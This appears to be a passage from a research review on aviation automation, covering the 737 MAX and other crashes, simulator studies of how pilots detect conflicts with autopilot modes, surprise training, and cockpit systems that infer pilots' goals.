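Dekker and Woods have used the 737 MAX crashes to argue generally about strong, silent and wrong automation. Automation is strong when it has the authority to act on its own, and silent when it is hard to observe. It is wrong when the situation it was built to handle, or that its sensors indicate, differs from the real one. MCAS responded correctly for an aircraft about to stall, but the real aircraft was not about to stall.

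They argue that every automated system acts on some model of the world, and that no model fits every situation. Sensors fail, and software components interact in ways nobody foresaw. When the model doesn't match the situation, the system will carry out a sensible action in the wrong circumstances. It cannot detect this by itself, so somebody else has to notice and redirect it. That person will often be too late if the machine gives little sign of what it is doing and is awkward to redirect. The more authority the machine has, the less time there is to intervene.

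Dekker and Woods reject the idea that each accident needs only its own repair. MCAS lacked the standard precaution of comparing two sensors because Boeing had not classed the software as critical to safety. The next mismatch will come from something else that engineers have classed as harmless. Dekker and Woods also object to people who study an accident afterwards and find a way out that the crew could have taken, since those people have time and information that the crew did not. They want designers to assume that powerful automation will misbehave, to test what happens when it does, and to give operators the means to see it and steer it back.

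The Turkish Airlines crash fits this description well. The autothrottle even pulled the levers back after the first officer had pushed them forward. Lion Air's cockpit was full of noise and vibration, however, and the Turkish crew had a flashing amber box around the airspeed. The automation was "silent" only in the sense that nothing in either cockpit showed the pilots which system was causing the trouble. The Patriot fits less well, because its crew made the final decision to fire. The computer had little authority in that engagement, but the crew had been trained to defer to it.

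People who put training first can reasonably reply that operators do not need to understand a fault to survive it. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) reported in a summary of its findings that every other crew with similar altimeter problems had dealt with them. Those crews did not need to know how the autothrottle worked to see that the speed was falling. Abandoning an unprepared approach, watching the airspeed and applying full thrust at a stall warning all work against faults that nobody has discovered yet. A captain who tells his colleague that he keeps having to trim the nose up gives that colleague a better chance of dealing with the problem, whatever its cause. A redesign, by contrast, fixes the faults that engineers know about, and sometimes only partly. From 2006, new 737s had software that compared the two radio altimeters, but tests after the crash showed that it could not always prevent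 an unwanted retard flare.

This reply explains much of the Turkish accident and some of the Lion Air one. It is weaker for the Ethiopian crew, who ran out of ways to move the stabiliser, and for the Patriot crew, whose trained habits were part of the problem. It also resembles Boeing's reasoning in 2004, when the company left a known hazard in place because it expected pilots to catch it. Pilots did catch it, until one crew missed it while teaching, running late and already expecting the engines to be at idle. Strauch's view that design, expertise and training must be considered together fits these cases better than either side's argument alone.

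### What the larger reviews count

A few accidents chosen for their detail are weak evidence of what usually goes wrong. Larger reviews help, but each has its own criteria for what to include.

The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) followed a crash at Nagoya in which the crew of an Airbus A300-600 and its autopilot worked against each other and 264 people died. The review team used accident and incident reports and confidential reports from pilots, according to a later analysis by the research organisation MITRE. It found that the problem was not confined to one manufacturer, airline or region. The team was also "very concerned about both the quality and the quantity of automation training", in a passage that Dekker quotes. It warned that pilots who did not learn how a system worked would make up their own explanation from what they saw it do.

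The FAA's next major review, in 2013, covered 26 accidents from 1996 to 2009 in which automation was a factor. Claims Journal (2013) reported that the review also drew on incident reports, cockpit audits and anonymous accounts from pilots.

Valerie Gawron compiled a separate list of 26 accidents and incidents. Another researcher later sorted them by what went wrong, placing some in more than one group. In 58 per cent of the cases, the operators had lost track of the situation while the automation was in control. In 36 per cent they had trouble getting the automation to do what they wanted, and in 27 per cent they were confused about what it was doing. Complex logic that behaved unexpectedly or unsuitably contributed to 61 per cent of the cases, and selecting the wrong mode or accidentally disengaging a system contributed to 38 per cent. Only 8 per cent, or about two cases, involved false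 inputs to the automation. The Turkish and 737 MAX crashes therefore illustrate a cause that seems uncommon, at least on this list.

These figures cannot show whether training or design is the bigger problem. A pilot who misunderstands the autothrottle may have been poorly trained, or the system may be needlessly hard to understand. The Turkish crew's belief about the left altimeter could be counted as a training problem or a design problem, so the totals depend on how the researcher classifies such cases.

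The reviews also started from cases where someone had already found an automation problem, so they cannot show how much danger automation adds overall. A specialist who was not involved in the 2013 review told Claims Journal that automation had made flying safer, even though pilots did not always understand it. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* instead used US records of accidents between 1983 and 1999 involving aircraft from three major manufacturers. Mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to the total, but automation problems did not. The reported test appears to rest on only 16 data points, so it could have missed a real effect, but the result is a useful check on the impression left by looking only at automation accidents.

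### The flights that never became accidents

Most conflicts between crews and machines do not end in a crash, and they often go unreported. The Dutch Safety Board examined data from 1,143 earlier flights by the aircraft that crashed near Amsterdam and found 148 false radio height readings. Similar incidents had occurred on the two days before the crash. The crews had not reported them because the fault did not return on the next flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Pilots sent the airline's safety department 550 reports in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters, the false landing gear warnings or an autothrottle in the wrong mode.

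Boeing received 12 reports of unwanted retard flare between 1999 and July 2009. It estimated that there were 456 cases of a false height with no failure warning in 2008 alone, though most of these would not have affected the autothrottle. The experience of the crews who coped would be the most useful evidence about training, but a count of accidents leaves them out. They may have understood the fault, or they may simply have noticed the speed and pushed the levers forward. If they usually just noticed the speed, then lessons in how the system works matter less than the habit of watching the airspeed.

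We can learn even less from accidents about machines that nobody had built. The Lion Air captain trimmed the nose up again and again, which would have given software plenty of evidence for inferring his goal. But MCAS was there to push the nose down when a pilot was pulling it up too far, and software that yielded to every determined pilot would also yield to one who was about to stall. To tell the two apart, it would have needed a reliable measurement of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and the sensor MCAS used was broken on that flight.

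## Whether trained operators notice when the machine's goal differs from theirs

Accident investigators study crews who missed a conflict between the machine's goal and their own, and seldom hear from crews who caught one. In a simulator, researchers can present the same conflict to every pilot, count how many notice it, and find out what those pilots knew beforehand.

### Conflicts that pilots had to approve

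Some automated systems propose an action and wait for the operator to agree, which engineers call management by consent. This protects operators only if they notice when a proposal is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether 30 Boeing 757 pilots would notice. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some descents the controller's instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

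The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot can notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft because it contradicts a number on the main display, but a pilot who does not know that a runway change can delete altitude limits has no reason to check them. Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved away from scanning all their instruments and instead check the indications that should confirm what they expect, so they tend to overlook unexpected changes.

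Olson and Sarter blamed a combination of poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

In a 1999 simulator study, some pilots used a system that loaded controllers' instructions directly into the autopilot and flight computer. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or tried to fix the autopilot, which they wrongly assumed was faulty. Typing the altitude themselves would have given them a chance to notice the error.

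Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation. The link to low trust in automation is odd, since one might expect distrustful pilots to check more carefully. It gives little support to the idea that pilots only need to learn to distrust the machine more. The dissertation and the 2001 article appear to describe the same research, so they should not count as two independent findings.

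Olson and Sarter did not compare pilots with different amounts of training, so their results cannot show whether teaching pilots about quirks such as the deleted altitude limits would have helped.

### Pilots who had just learned the logic

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested pilots immediately after teaching them how an autopilot worked. They had designed the autopilot for a simulator in Toulouse, drawing on the logic of real ones, and had analysed it for likely conflicts before the test.

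The researchers used a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between possible states. One token represented the autopilot's actual state and another the state the pilot had reason to believe it was in. Both tokens moved when the pilot selected a mode, but only the autopilot's token moved when the autopilot changed mode and the pilot missed it. Any later step that needed both tokens in the original state then became impossible. The researchers treated this dead end as a sign of a conflict, and they found three conflicts.

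The researchers told ten pilots from general aviation, which mostly means light aircraft, that the autopilot would behave abnormally. In a 20-minute tutorial, the pilots learned its logic and heard about real flights on which similar behaviour had confused the crew. They had to recall the logic correctly at least twice before an hour of simulator training, in which they experienced the abnormal behaviours, explained them and practised recovering. They repeated the logic once more before the 15-minute test.

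| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed when the pilot wanted to level off, because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, so the aircraft climbed past its target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off when the pilot wanted to descend, because the aircraft was close to its maximum speed | 9 | 8 | 1 |

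The first conflict was the most dangerous, because the controller had ordered the aircraft to level off to avoid another 600 feet above. Eight of the nine pilots who faced it climbed too high. Afterwards all eight said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the climb, although the researchers had recorded one of them as detecting the conflict at the time. They had been busy entering the controller's instructions. The tenth pilot foresaw the conflict and prevented it by slowing down. His success is the experiment's best evidence that knowing the automation's logic can help.

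All the pilots noticed the second conflict, even though the overspeed alarm had silenced the autopilot-disconnect alarm. They said they had been watching the altimeter because the aircraft was about to reach its target altitude. Yet half of them took at least 18 seconds to make their first useful response, although they only had to press the autopilot button.

The third conflict combined two rules that the pilots had learned. When the aircraft nears its maximum speed, the autopilot climbs, unless the target altitude is below the aircraft. In that case it levels off, because a climb cannot reach the target. Only one pilot said he had understood this, and the others thought the autopilot had failed. Olson calls knowledge that people have but cannot apply when needed "inert knowledge", and says it is common with automated systems, especially for actions operators seldom perform.

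More practice at combining the rules might have helped with the third conflict. It would probably have helped less with the first, because pilots who were looking at the control panel could not apply any rule to a climb they had not seen. Mode training therefore has to get pilots to look at the right time as well as understand what they see.

The experiment had no untrained comparison group, so the training may have helped more than the results suggest. The pilots had between 10 and 1,000 hours of experience with automated flight decks, and airline pilots might have done better. All the pilots in the experiment faced the conflicts in the same order, and the researchers had chosen cases where they expected the displays to be inadequate. But the pilots had also just finished their lessons and knew that something would go wrong, advantages that an airline crew usually lacks.

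Pizziol and colleagues thought redesigning the mode changes, where possible, would be the most effective remedy. For the third conflict, they suggested a message explaining that the aircraft had levelled off because its speed was too high and the selected vertical speed was inconsistent. They recommended recurrent training as a supplement.

### How often pilots are surprised in service

These experiments packed several conflicts into a short session. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to find out how often they meet such conflicts at work. They estimated that a pilot experiences about three automation surprises a year. The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Fewer than 10 per cent of these put the aircraft in an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less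 flying experience, in more complex control modes, and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

*Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) uses the same survey to compare two explanations. The first is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it, in which case training should make them less complacent. The second is that pilots interpret what they see through their existing understanding of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. If so, training should give them practice with ambiguous and conflicting information.

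The answers fitted the second explanation better. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent said it had not changed their trust in the automation. The most common cause they named was a system malfunction, at 63 per cent, followed by a wrong manual input at 24 per cent and a lack of knowledge of the aircraft's systems at 19 per cent. Only 12 per cent named excessive trust or complacency. Because aircraft systems are so reliable, the researchers inferred that pilots who reported a malfunction had misunderstood the system. That is a bold reading, but the pilots in Toulouse did make the same mistake when they reported a failure in an autopilot that was following its rules.

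The survey is weaker evidence against complacency, because complacent people may not know they are complacent or want to admit it. Of the pilots who said how they had discovered their last surprise, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves, 7 per cent had received an automatic alert and 5 per cent had heard about it from the other pilot. The survey also leaves out every conflict that nobody noticed, so the eight pilots who climbed too high in Toulouse would have reported no surprise.

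The low figure for the other pilot matters because training relies on crew members to catch each other's errors. Pilots may remember their own discoveries better than their colleagues' help, and some mismatches become obvious to both pilots at once. Still, if callouts caught most conflicts, more pilots would probably credit the person beside them. The paper also quotes the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's conclusion about errors with flight management systems: "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". The team thought that training could improve but that such complex systems also needed other safeguards.

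### Practising emergencies in more than one form

Pilots can also learn to handle surprises without studying every mode in more detail. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well ordinary emergency training prepares pilots for surprises. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency matched the version practised in training, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

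The drills had taught the pilots what to do once they knew which emergency they faced. In a predictable drill, pilots already know which emergency is coming, so they get little practice in recognising it. Geven regards recognition as a separate skill that pilots have to learn. Casner recommends varying the exercises and sometimes surprising pilots.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO tested this kind of training on 20 airline pilots in 2018. The pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them had little experience with. They practised handling engine and rudder failures over 14 short runs, which took about half an hour of flying.

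Ten pilots practised with predictable failures. The instructors told them in advance what would fail and how to respond, then had them repeat the exercise. For the other ten, the instructors mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the side affected and the wind. At the start of each pair of runs, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and they explained the problem after the first run.

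Both groups then took the same surprise test. One engine gradually lost power during takeoff from an unfamiliar airport, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each failure separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both. If the aircraft became too slow with much more thrust from one engine than the other, it would roll out of control.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the second group lost control in the air. As the aircraft slowed to its minimum control speed, pilots with varied training used an average of 19 per cent of full throttle on the good engine, while the others used 56 per cent, which made the roll harder to stop. The pilots with varied training also found the events less surprising and easier to understand.

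This is strong support for varied practice from such a small experiment, but the benefit was specific. The varied training seems to have helped pilots respond to a problem that was already affecting the controls, but the groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they correctly identified either failure. It also made no significant difference in a separate test where the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low. The pilots had learned something about uneven thrust from half an hour of practice with it, but apparently little about surprises in general.

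The researchers tested the pilots soon after training, so nobody knows how long the advantage would last. The pilots also flew by hand and faced mechanical failures, so the experiment supports varied practice for events in which the aircraft visibly malfunctions and the pilot can work out a response from familiar principles. It did not test whether the same method would help a crew notice an autopilot flying smoothly toward the wrong target. An airline could test this by varying mode conflicts in the same way, without warning the crew and while other work distracts them.

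### Being startled and getting stuck

Training for surprise has to address both surprise and startle, which people often confuse. Landman (2017) describes surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected. Startle is a more physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow, silent mode change can surprise a pilot without startling them. Lightning can startle even a pilot who expects it because they are flying near a thunderstorm.

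Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, measured startle and surprise separately in 26 professional pilots. Each pilot flew eight short flights in a moving simulator. Two flights were normal, and the others included events such as a lightning strike, cargo breaking loose, a false stall warning and a main display going blank. While flying, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and pressed a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Their reaction times showed how much attention they had to spare.

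Pilots who reported being more startled by an event responded to the numbers more slowly. The researchers found no significant link between surprise and response speed. However, they measured performance only for the first 28 seconds after each event, and a pilot may spend much longer trying to understand a puzzling machine. They also measured startle and surprise with questionnaires that the pilots completed after each flight.

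If startle causes most of the immediate harm, pilots may benefit from learning to steady themselves before diagnosing a problem. NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, worked with the airline KLM to develop a simple technique for this and a session to teach it. They designed the session to fit the time and equipment available in normal recurrent training, and trained 40 airline pilots with it. Such training could help when a control column starts shaking at takeoff, as it did on the Lion Air flight, but it would do little for a crew like the one approaching Strasbourg, whose aircraft did nothing startling until it was too late.

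Operators who notice a conflict can also become absorbed in it. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, report an experiment in which a conflict with the automation led to perseveration and attentional tunnelling. Perseveration means persisting with a response that no longer works. Attentional tunnelling means concentrating so narrowly on one thing that you miss other important information. A pilot absorbed in correcting the autopilot may stop watching the altitude or fail to hear an alarm.

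*Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016) describes research on a related problem, cognitive lock-up, in which people spend longer on the first failure than on later ones. The researchers found that this tendency was related to an operator's working memory and ability to sustain attention. Selection may therefore help as well as training, since some people may be more prone to lock-up than others.

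Designers can also try to break the operator's fixation. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay tested "cognitive countermeasures", interface changes intended to draw attention away from whatever has captured it. These appeared to reduce excessive focus among people operating an unmanned ground vehicle. *Momentary lapse of control* suggests why an outside reminder might help. Stress can temporarily impair the parts of a healthy brain that control attention, so a fixated operator may be less able to decide to step back. Training people to avoid fixation relies on this same ability to control attention.

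### The practice that automation takes away

Pilots in experiments have usually just practised the skills they need, whereas at work automation gives them fewer chances to practise. This loss of practice is the central point of Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which concerned industrial plants as well as aircraft.

Physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with a few actions, but after long enough watching a machine do the work, they may overshoot and have to correct, as an inexperienced operator does. When the process then behaves strangely, the operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own loss of skill. And because people usually take over when something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

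Knowledge fades in a similar way. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, so they understand and remember little from classroom lessons without practical exercises. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

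Watching the machine does not make up for the lost practice. Research on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms had to detect rare failures, which left open who would notice when an alarm failed.

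The better the automation works, the fewer chances operators have to practise, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She also suggested teaching them general strategies for unpredictable faults. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. The Delft experiment gives some support to teaching general principles, provided the new problem depends on the principles people have practised.

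Recent work suggests that disuse over months or years is only part of the problem. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students to prevent collisions by hand in a simulated air traffic control task. Half then worked with automation that resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. The other half used a simpler aid that highlighted pairs of aircraft converging at the same altitude and left the decision to the students. In both groups, the automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six, which the students had to find and resolve.

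The students whose automation did more took longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. They had practised the manual task the same day, so lack of practice over months cannot explain the difference. More likely, they had been following the traffic less closely. Bainbridge described this problem too. People who control a process by hand keep a running picture of it in their heads, and some plant operators arrived up to half an hour before a shift to build it. A pilot who has flown by hand all week can still lose track of the situation during ten minutes on autopilot.

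Students in both groups resolved fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when they were more tired or had a higher workload than usual, and more when they trusted the automation more than usual. But an earlier experiment with the same task found that people responded more slowly when their trust rose. Griffiths and colleagues call for more research before anyone builds a system that adapts to an operator's fatigue, workload or trust. The study also tested students rather than professional controllers, and the automation failed by doing nothing rather than by steering towards a goal they did not want.

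### Training people to do less or more

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's "irony" into a wider criticism of how industries deal with human error. They argue that the usual remedies can increase the problems they are supposed to solve. People keep complex systems working by adapting to situations that nobody planned for, yet training, procedures, design and automation all tend to treat variation in what people do as a defect to control.

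Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish between training that makes people "shorter", by restricting them to exactly what the task is supposed to require, and training that makes them "longer", by extending what they can do. Nobody can fly a modern airliner by intuition, so pilots need the second kind. Hollnagel and Dekker believe Boeing denied it to 737 MAX pilots by insisting they needed no additional training and leaving them unaware of MCAS.

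The two simulator experiments on emergencies fit this distinction fairly well. People who practise a predictable drill learn to perform that drill very well, while varied practice gives them experience they can adapt. But the distinction is less useful for deciding how much freedom to give operators. The Turkish Airlines captain also adapted, by continuing an approach he should have abandoned. Hollnagel and Dekker point to research showing that departing from procedures can be safer in unusual situations, but a crew still has to recognise that its situation is unusual.

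Their criticism applies to redesigned machines as much as to training. Designers work from a picture of how people will do a job, which always differs from how people actually do it. Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams whose new monitoring system needed an elaborate setup before each operation to make it show what they needed. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the system never produced it without that setup. A machine that infers its operator's goals would depend on a similar picture of the work.

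## Whether machines can infer goals well enough to help

Trained pilots missed many of the conflicts that researchers staged in simulators, so a machine that noticed such conflicts could be useful. It would have to identify the pilot's goal correctly and in time, and then act in a way that leaves the pilot better off. Most trials measure only some of these things. A program can label every task correctly and still add to the pilot's work, and the helicopter pilots in Delft liked the advisory display even though it worsened their decisions. Good results for accuracy, workload or acceptance therefore do not show that a machine makes flying safer.

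### The Army's test of its helicopter associate

The US Army tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in a Boeing simulator in February and March 1998, before trying it in flight. Eight pilots worked in four crews that trained and flew together, as they would in the field. According to Miller, each pilot first had about 25 hours of instruction over two weeks, with an average of 13.9 hours in the classroom and 10.8 in the simulator.

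Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes. They had the associate on half of these flights, and on the rest they had the same advanced sensors, radios and targeting systems without the software that linked the equipment to the crew's tasks. This was a fairly demanding comparison because the cockpit was already highly automated without the associate. People played the operations centre, the artillery and the accompanying aircraft, and the crews chose their own tactics on the full missions.

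The pilots rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The average was 46 points with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of mental, physical and time demands and effort all fell, but their ratings of their own performance did not differ. On another questionnaire, they thought the associate made them about half a point more effective on a scale of one to five.

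Engineers had built the intent estimation for only one task, "Actions on Contact", the crew's response to an unexpected enemy. The pilots gave it 4.15 out of 5 for how often it recognised this task when it should have, where 4 meant "frequently". They gave it 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it announced the task when they meant to continue past the threat. These ratings are the pilots' impressions of frequency and can't be converted into an accuracy rate. Miller reports no comparison between the associate's inferences and a record of what the crews intended.

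The team wanted the associate to distinguish this response better from an attack the crew had planned. The two probably look similar from the cockpit controls, because the crew manoeuvres and aims weapons at an enemy in both.

The pilots tolerated these mistakes. They could switch off any of the associate's display functions, but all eight left everything on during the full missions. They rated the usefulness of the four small buttons that showed the inferred tasks between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, although some complained that they had not had enough training with them. Miller suggests that the buttons and the associate's predictable behaviour may have made its errors easier to accept.

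The lower workload came from the whole associate, which also merged sensor data, suggested routes and rearranged the displays. Much of that could have worked from the mission plan and sensors without inferring anything about the crew. The pilots also knew which version they were flying. The trial is reasonable evidence that an associate can make a difficult mission feel easier, but the team was still analysing the crews' actual performance when Miller wrote.

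### How accurately machines recognise tasks and decisions

The best accuracy figure comes from a much narrower problem. The hidden Markov model in the A-PiMod project had to identify which of eight cockpit tasks a crew was performing. On two recorded flights kept out of its training data, it chose the wrong task for 0.69 per cent of the data points, which would be about 25 seconds in an hour of flying. The error rate fell to 0.39 per cent when the researchers left out periods in which the pilots were only monitoring.

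However, the problem was easy, because a pilot who moves the flap lever is almost certainly setting the flaps. The researchers attributed the model's accuracy to this close match between controls and tasks, and thought accuracy might fall when they added more complex tasks. The crews also flew similar scripted scenarios, so the test flights resembled the ones the model had learned from. Even so, the model recognised tasks slightly later than the expert who labelled the recordings, possibly because the expert could see a pilot reaching for a control.

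Predicting a decision is harder than identifying a task already under way. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Cognitive Shadow that learned how three experienced pilots decided whether to continue an unstable approach or go around. It used 15 facts about each simulated situation. Models of individual pilots predicted about 89 per cent of their decisions, and a model of the group predicted all of them. Because the study included only three pilots, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model would predict another pilot's decisions.

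Cognitive Shadow notifies a pilot whose choice differs from its prediction. If the individual models are wrong 11 per cent of the time, a pilot who decided as usual would get a notification for about one decision in nine. The program also relies on the pilot's past decisions being a good guide. A reminder would help a tired pilot who carries on with a bad approach they would usually abandon. But a pilot may also break a habit because this approach is different, and the notification would then favour a goal that the pilot has good reason to abandon.

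### Why rare intentions cause so many false alarms

The events researchers want to study are far more common in experiments than in ordinary work, which makes detectors look better than they would in actual use.

Suppose that a certain intention occurs once in 1,000 situations. A machine detects it 99 per cent of the time when it is present, and wrongly reports it in 2 per cent of the situations where it is absent. In 100,000 situations, the results would be:

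| | Intention present | Intention absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine raises an alert | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| Machine stays silent | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alerts, or about 5 per cent, are correct. The machine misses almost no real cases, but the operator gets about 20 false alarms for every correct alert. By the reasoning in the go-around example, such an alert is worth giving only if missing a real case is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. The actual threshold is higher, because each false alarm also makes the operator less likely to respond to the next alert.

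Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more than detecting the last 1 per cent of real cases, which would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about half would be.

The machine could also check for the intention to go around only when it is more likely. If pilots go around on one in ten approaches in very bad weather, about 85 per cent of the original detector's alerts on those approaches would be correct.

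Another option is to wait for a second clue. Suppose the second clue is present in 90 per cent of real cases and 2 per cent of false alarms. If the machine required both clues, about 69 per cent of its alerts would be correct, but it would catch only 89 of the 100 real cases. This works only if the two clues fail for different reasons, so two signals from the same broken sensor would not provide the same protection.

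An assistant called FETA tracked pilots' eyes and told them to check an instrument when their gaze patterns differed too much from those of 16 experienced airline pilots. Causse and colleagues report that five professional pilots looked at neglected instruments more often with FETA. In the easier scenarios, however, it slightly increased their workload and they held their speed less accurately. Schwerd and Schulte later added flight data so that the assistant could judge whether a lapse in attention mattered, which substantially reduced unnecessary alerts while still catching inadequate monitoring.

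The published results for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, A-PiMod and Cognitive Shadow do not include a false alarm rate from ordinary operations. These systems' accuracy in a simulator is therefore a poor guide to how often a crew would have good reason to believe them.

### Listening for the pilot's goal

The AgendaManager is one of the few systems that researchers have tested specifically on goal conflicts. Funk and Braune (1999), in *The AgendaManager*, describe how it identified the pilot's goals from radio replies. When a controller assigns an altitude, speed or heading, the pilot has to repeat it over the radio. The AgendaManager used speech recognition to pick out the number and compared it with the autopilot's target. If a pilot accepted a descent to 9,000 feet but set the autopilot to 8,000, an amber message appeared.

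The program also monitored progress toward each goal and put the most urgent matters at the top of its display. It gave no commands to the aircraft. Funk and Braune wanted a memory aid that left the pilot in control and needed little attention.

Eight airline pilots each flew two half-hour scenarios in a simulator, one with the AgendaManager and one with a conventional alerting system that reported equipment faults. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good.

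| Measure | AgendaManager | Conventional system | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | 0.057 |
| Time to resolve a conflict | 34.7 seconds | 53.6 seconds | 0.082 |
| Correct choices between flying and equipment tasks | 72% | 46% | 0.031 |
| Time with all tasks in a satisfactory state | 65% | 52% | 0.025 |
| Time to correct an equipment fault | 19.5 seconds | 19.6 seconds | 0.981 |

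The equal times for equipment faults are reassuring, because both systems reported those faults, so neither should have had an advantage. Funk and Braune call the difference in corrected conflicts significant at the 5 per cent level, but the figure in their table is just outside it. With only eight pilots, this discrepancy matters less than the size of the improvement, which is large enough to justify a bigger trial.

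The program also had some human help in getting its perfect score. The speech recogniser failed to identify 5 to 10 per cent of the pilots' goals, so the experimenter had to enter them by hand. Without those entries, the program could have missed some conflicts. The simulator was fairly basic and had one seat, although all the pilots normally flew in crews of two. The pilots also got better at programming the autopilot between the first scenario and the second, which suggests they had not had enough practice.

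The method is attractive because pilots have to repeat clearances anyway, so the machine gets a stated goal without extra work for them, a new interface or guesswork. But it only captures goals that pilots say on the radio, so the AgendaManager as tested would have missed the Strasbourg captain's briefing to his co-pilot.

Cha (1998), in *Developing an Embedded Method to Recognize Human Pilot Intentions*, tried to fill this gap by combining speech with inference from the pilot's actions. Pilots would not have to announce every goal, and they could correct the machine by speaking when it misinterpreted an action. In simulated flights with pilots, the combination recognised intentions "with a certain degree of accuracy", which is too vague to compare with other systems.

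Funk and Braune thought that better speech recognition and the planned delivery of clearances by data link made further development worthwhile. A data link would prevent mishearing, but it would give the machine the controller's goal, which may differ from the pilot's if the pilot has misread the message or is about to refuse it.

### Whether the help changes what pilots do

A team at the Bundeswehr University Munich has developed and tested an associate for military helicopter crews who also direct several reconnaissance drones (Brand and Schulte, 2021, *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*). The associate works out what the pilots are doing from their gaze, speech and use of the controls, and compares this with the tasks the mission plan requires. If they neglect a task, the associate first tries to draw their attention to it. If they are too busy, it simplifies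 the work, and it takes over a task only as a last resort.

In one simulated mission, a pilot took off with a heavy load from a landing zone that enemy troops were approaching. The pilot was too busy taking off and navigating to complete the checklist that activates the helicopter's electronic warfare system. The associate detected the missing steps, estimated that the pilot was overloaded, and completed them. The pilot rated this help 6 out of 7. On other flights, the associate lowered the landing gear just before touchdown or changed the route shortly before the crew detected a threat. Brand and Schulte report that the associate prevented the total loss of the helicopter several times.

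They also reviewed 45 of its interventions with the crews. The pilots felt supported in 84 per cent of cases, found 87 per cent of the interventions useful, and considered the type of help appropriate in 93 per cent. They were less satisfied with the timing, which they approved of in 78 per cent, and they clearly understood which type of help they were getting in only 78 per cent.

These near misses are more informative than a general report that pilots liked the associate, because each one shows a specific error and its likely consequence. But Brand and Schulte did not compare the same missions with and without the associate. A crew without it might have checked the landing gear more carefully, knowing that nothing else would. The ratings also exclude tasks that both the crew and the associate missed, because there was no intervention to rate. Brand and Schulte describe the study as exploratory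 and acknowledge that the small number of pilots and the complex missions make it hard to reproduce exactly.

Seven professional pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator with and without HARVIS, an assistant that advises pilots to go around when an approach becomes unstable. Causse and colleagues report that HARVIS significantly improved the accuracy and timing of the pilots' decisions but did not significantly reduce their workload. They also warn that pilots might become complacent. Alexandre Duchevet, one of the reviewers, also worked on HARVIS, so this is not an outside assessment.

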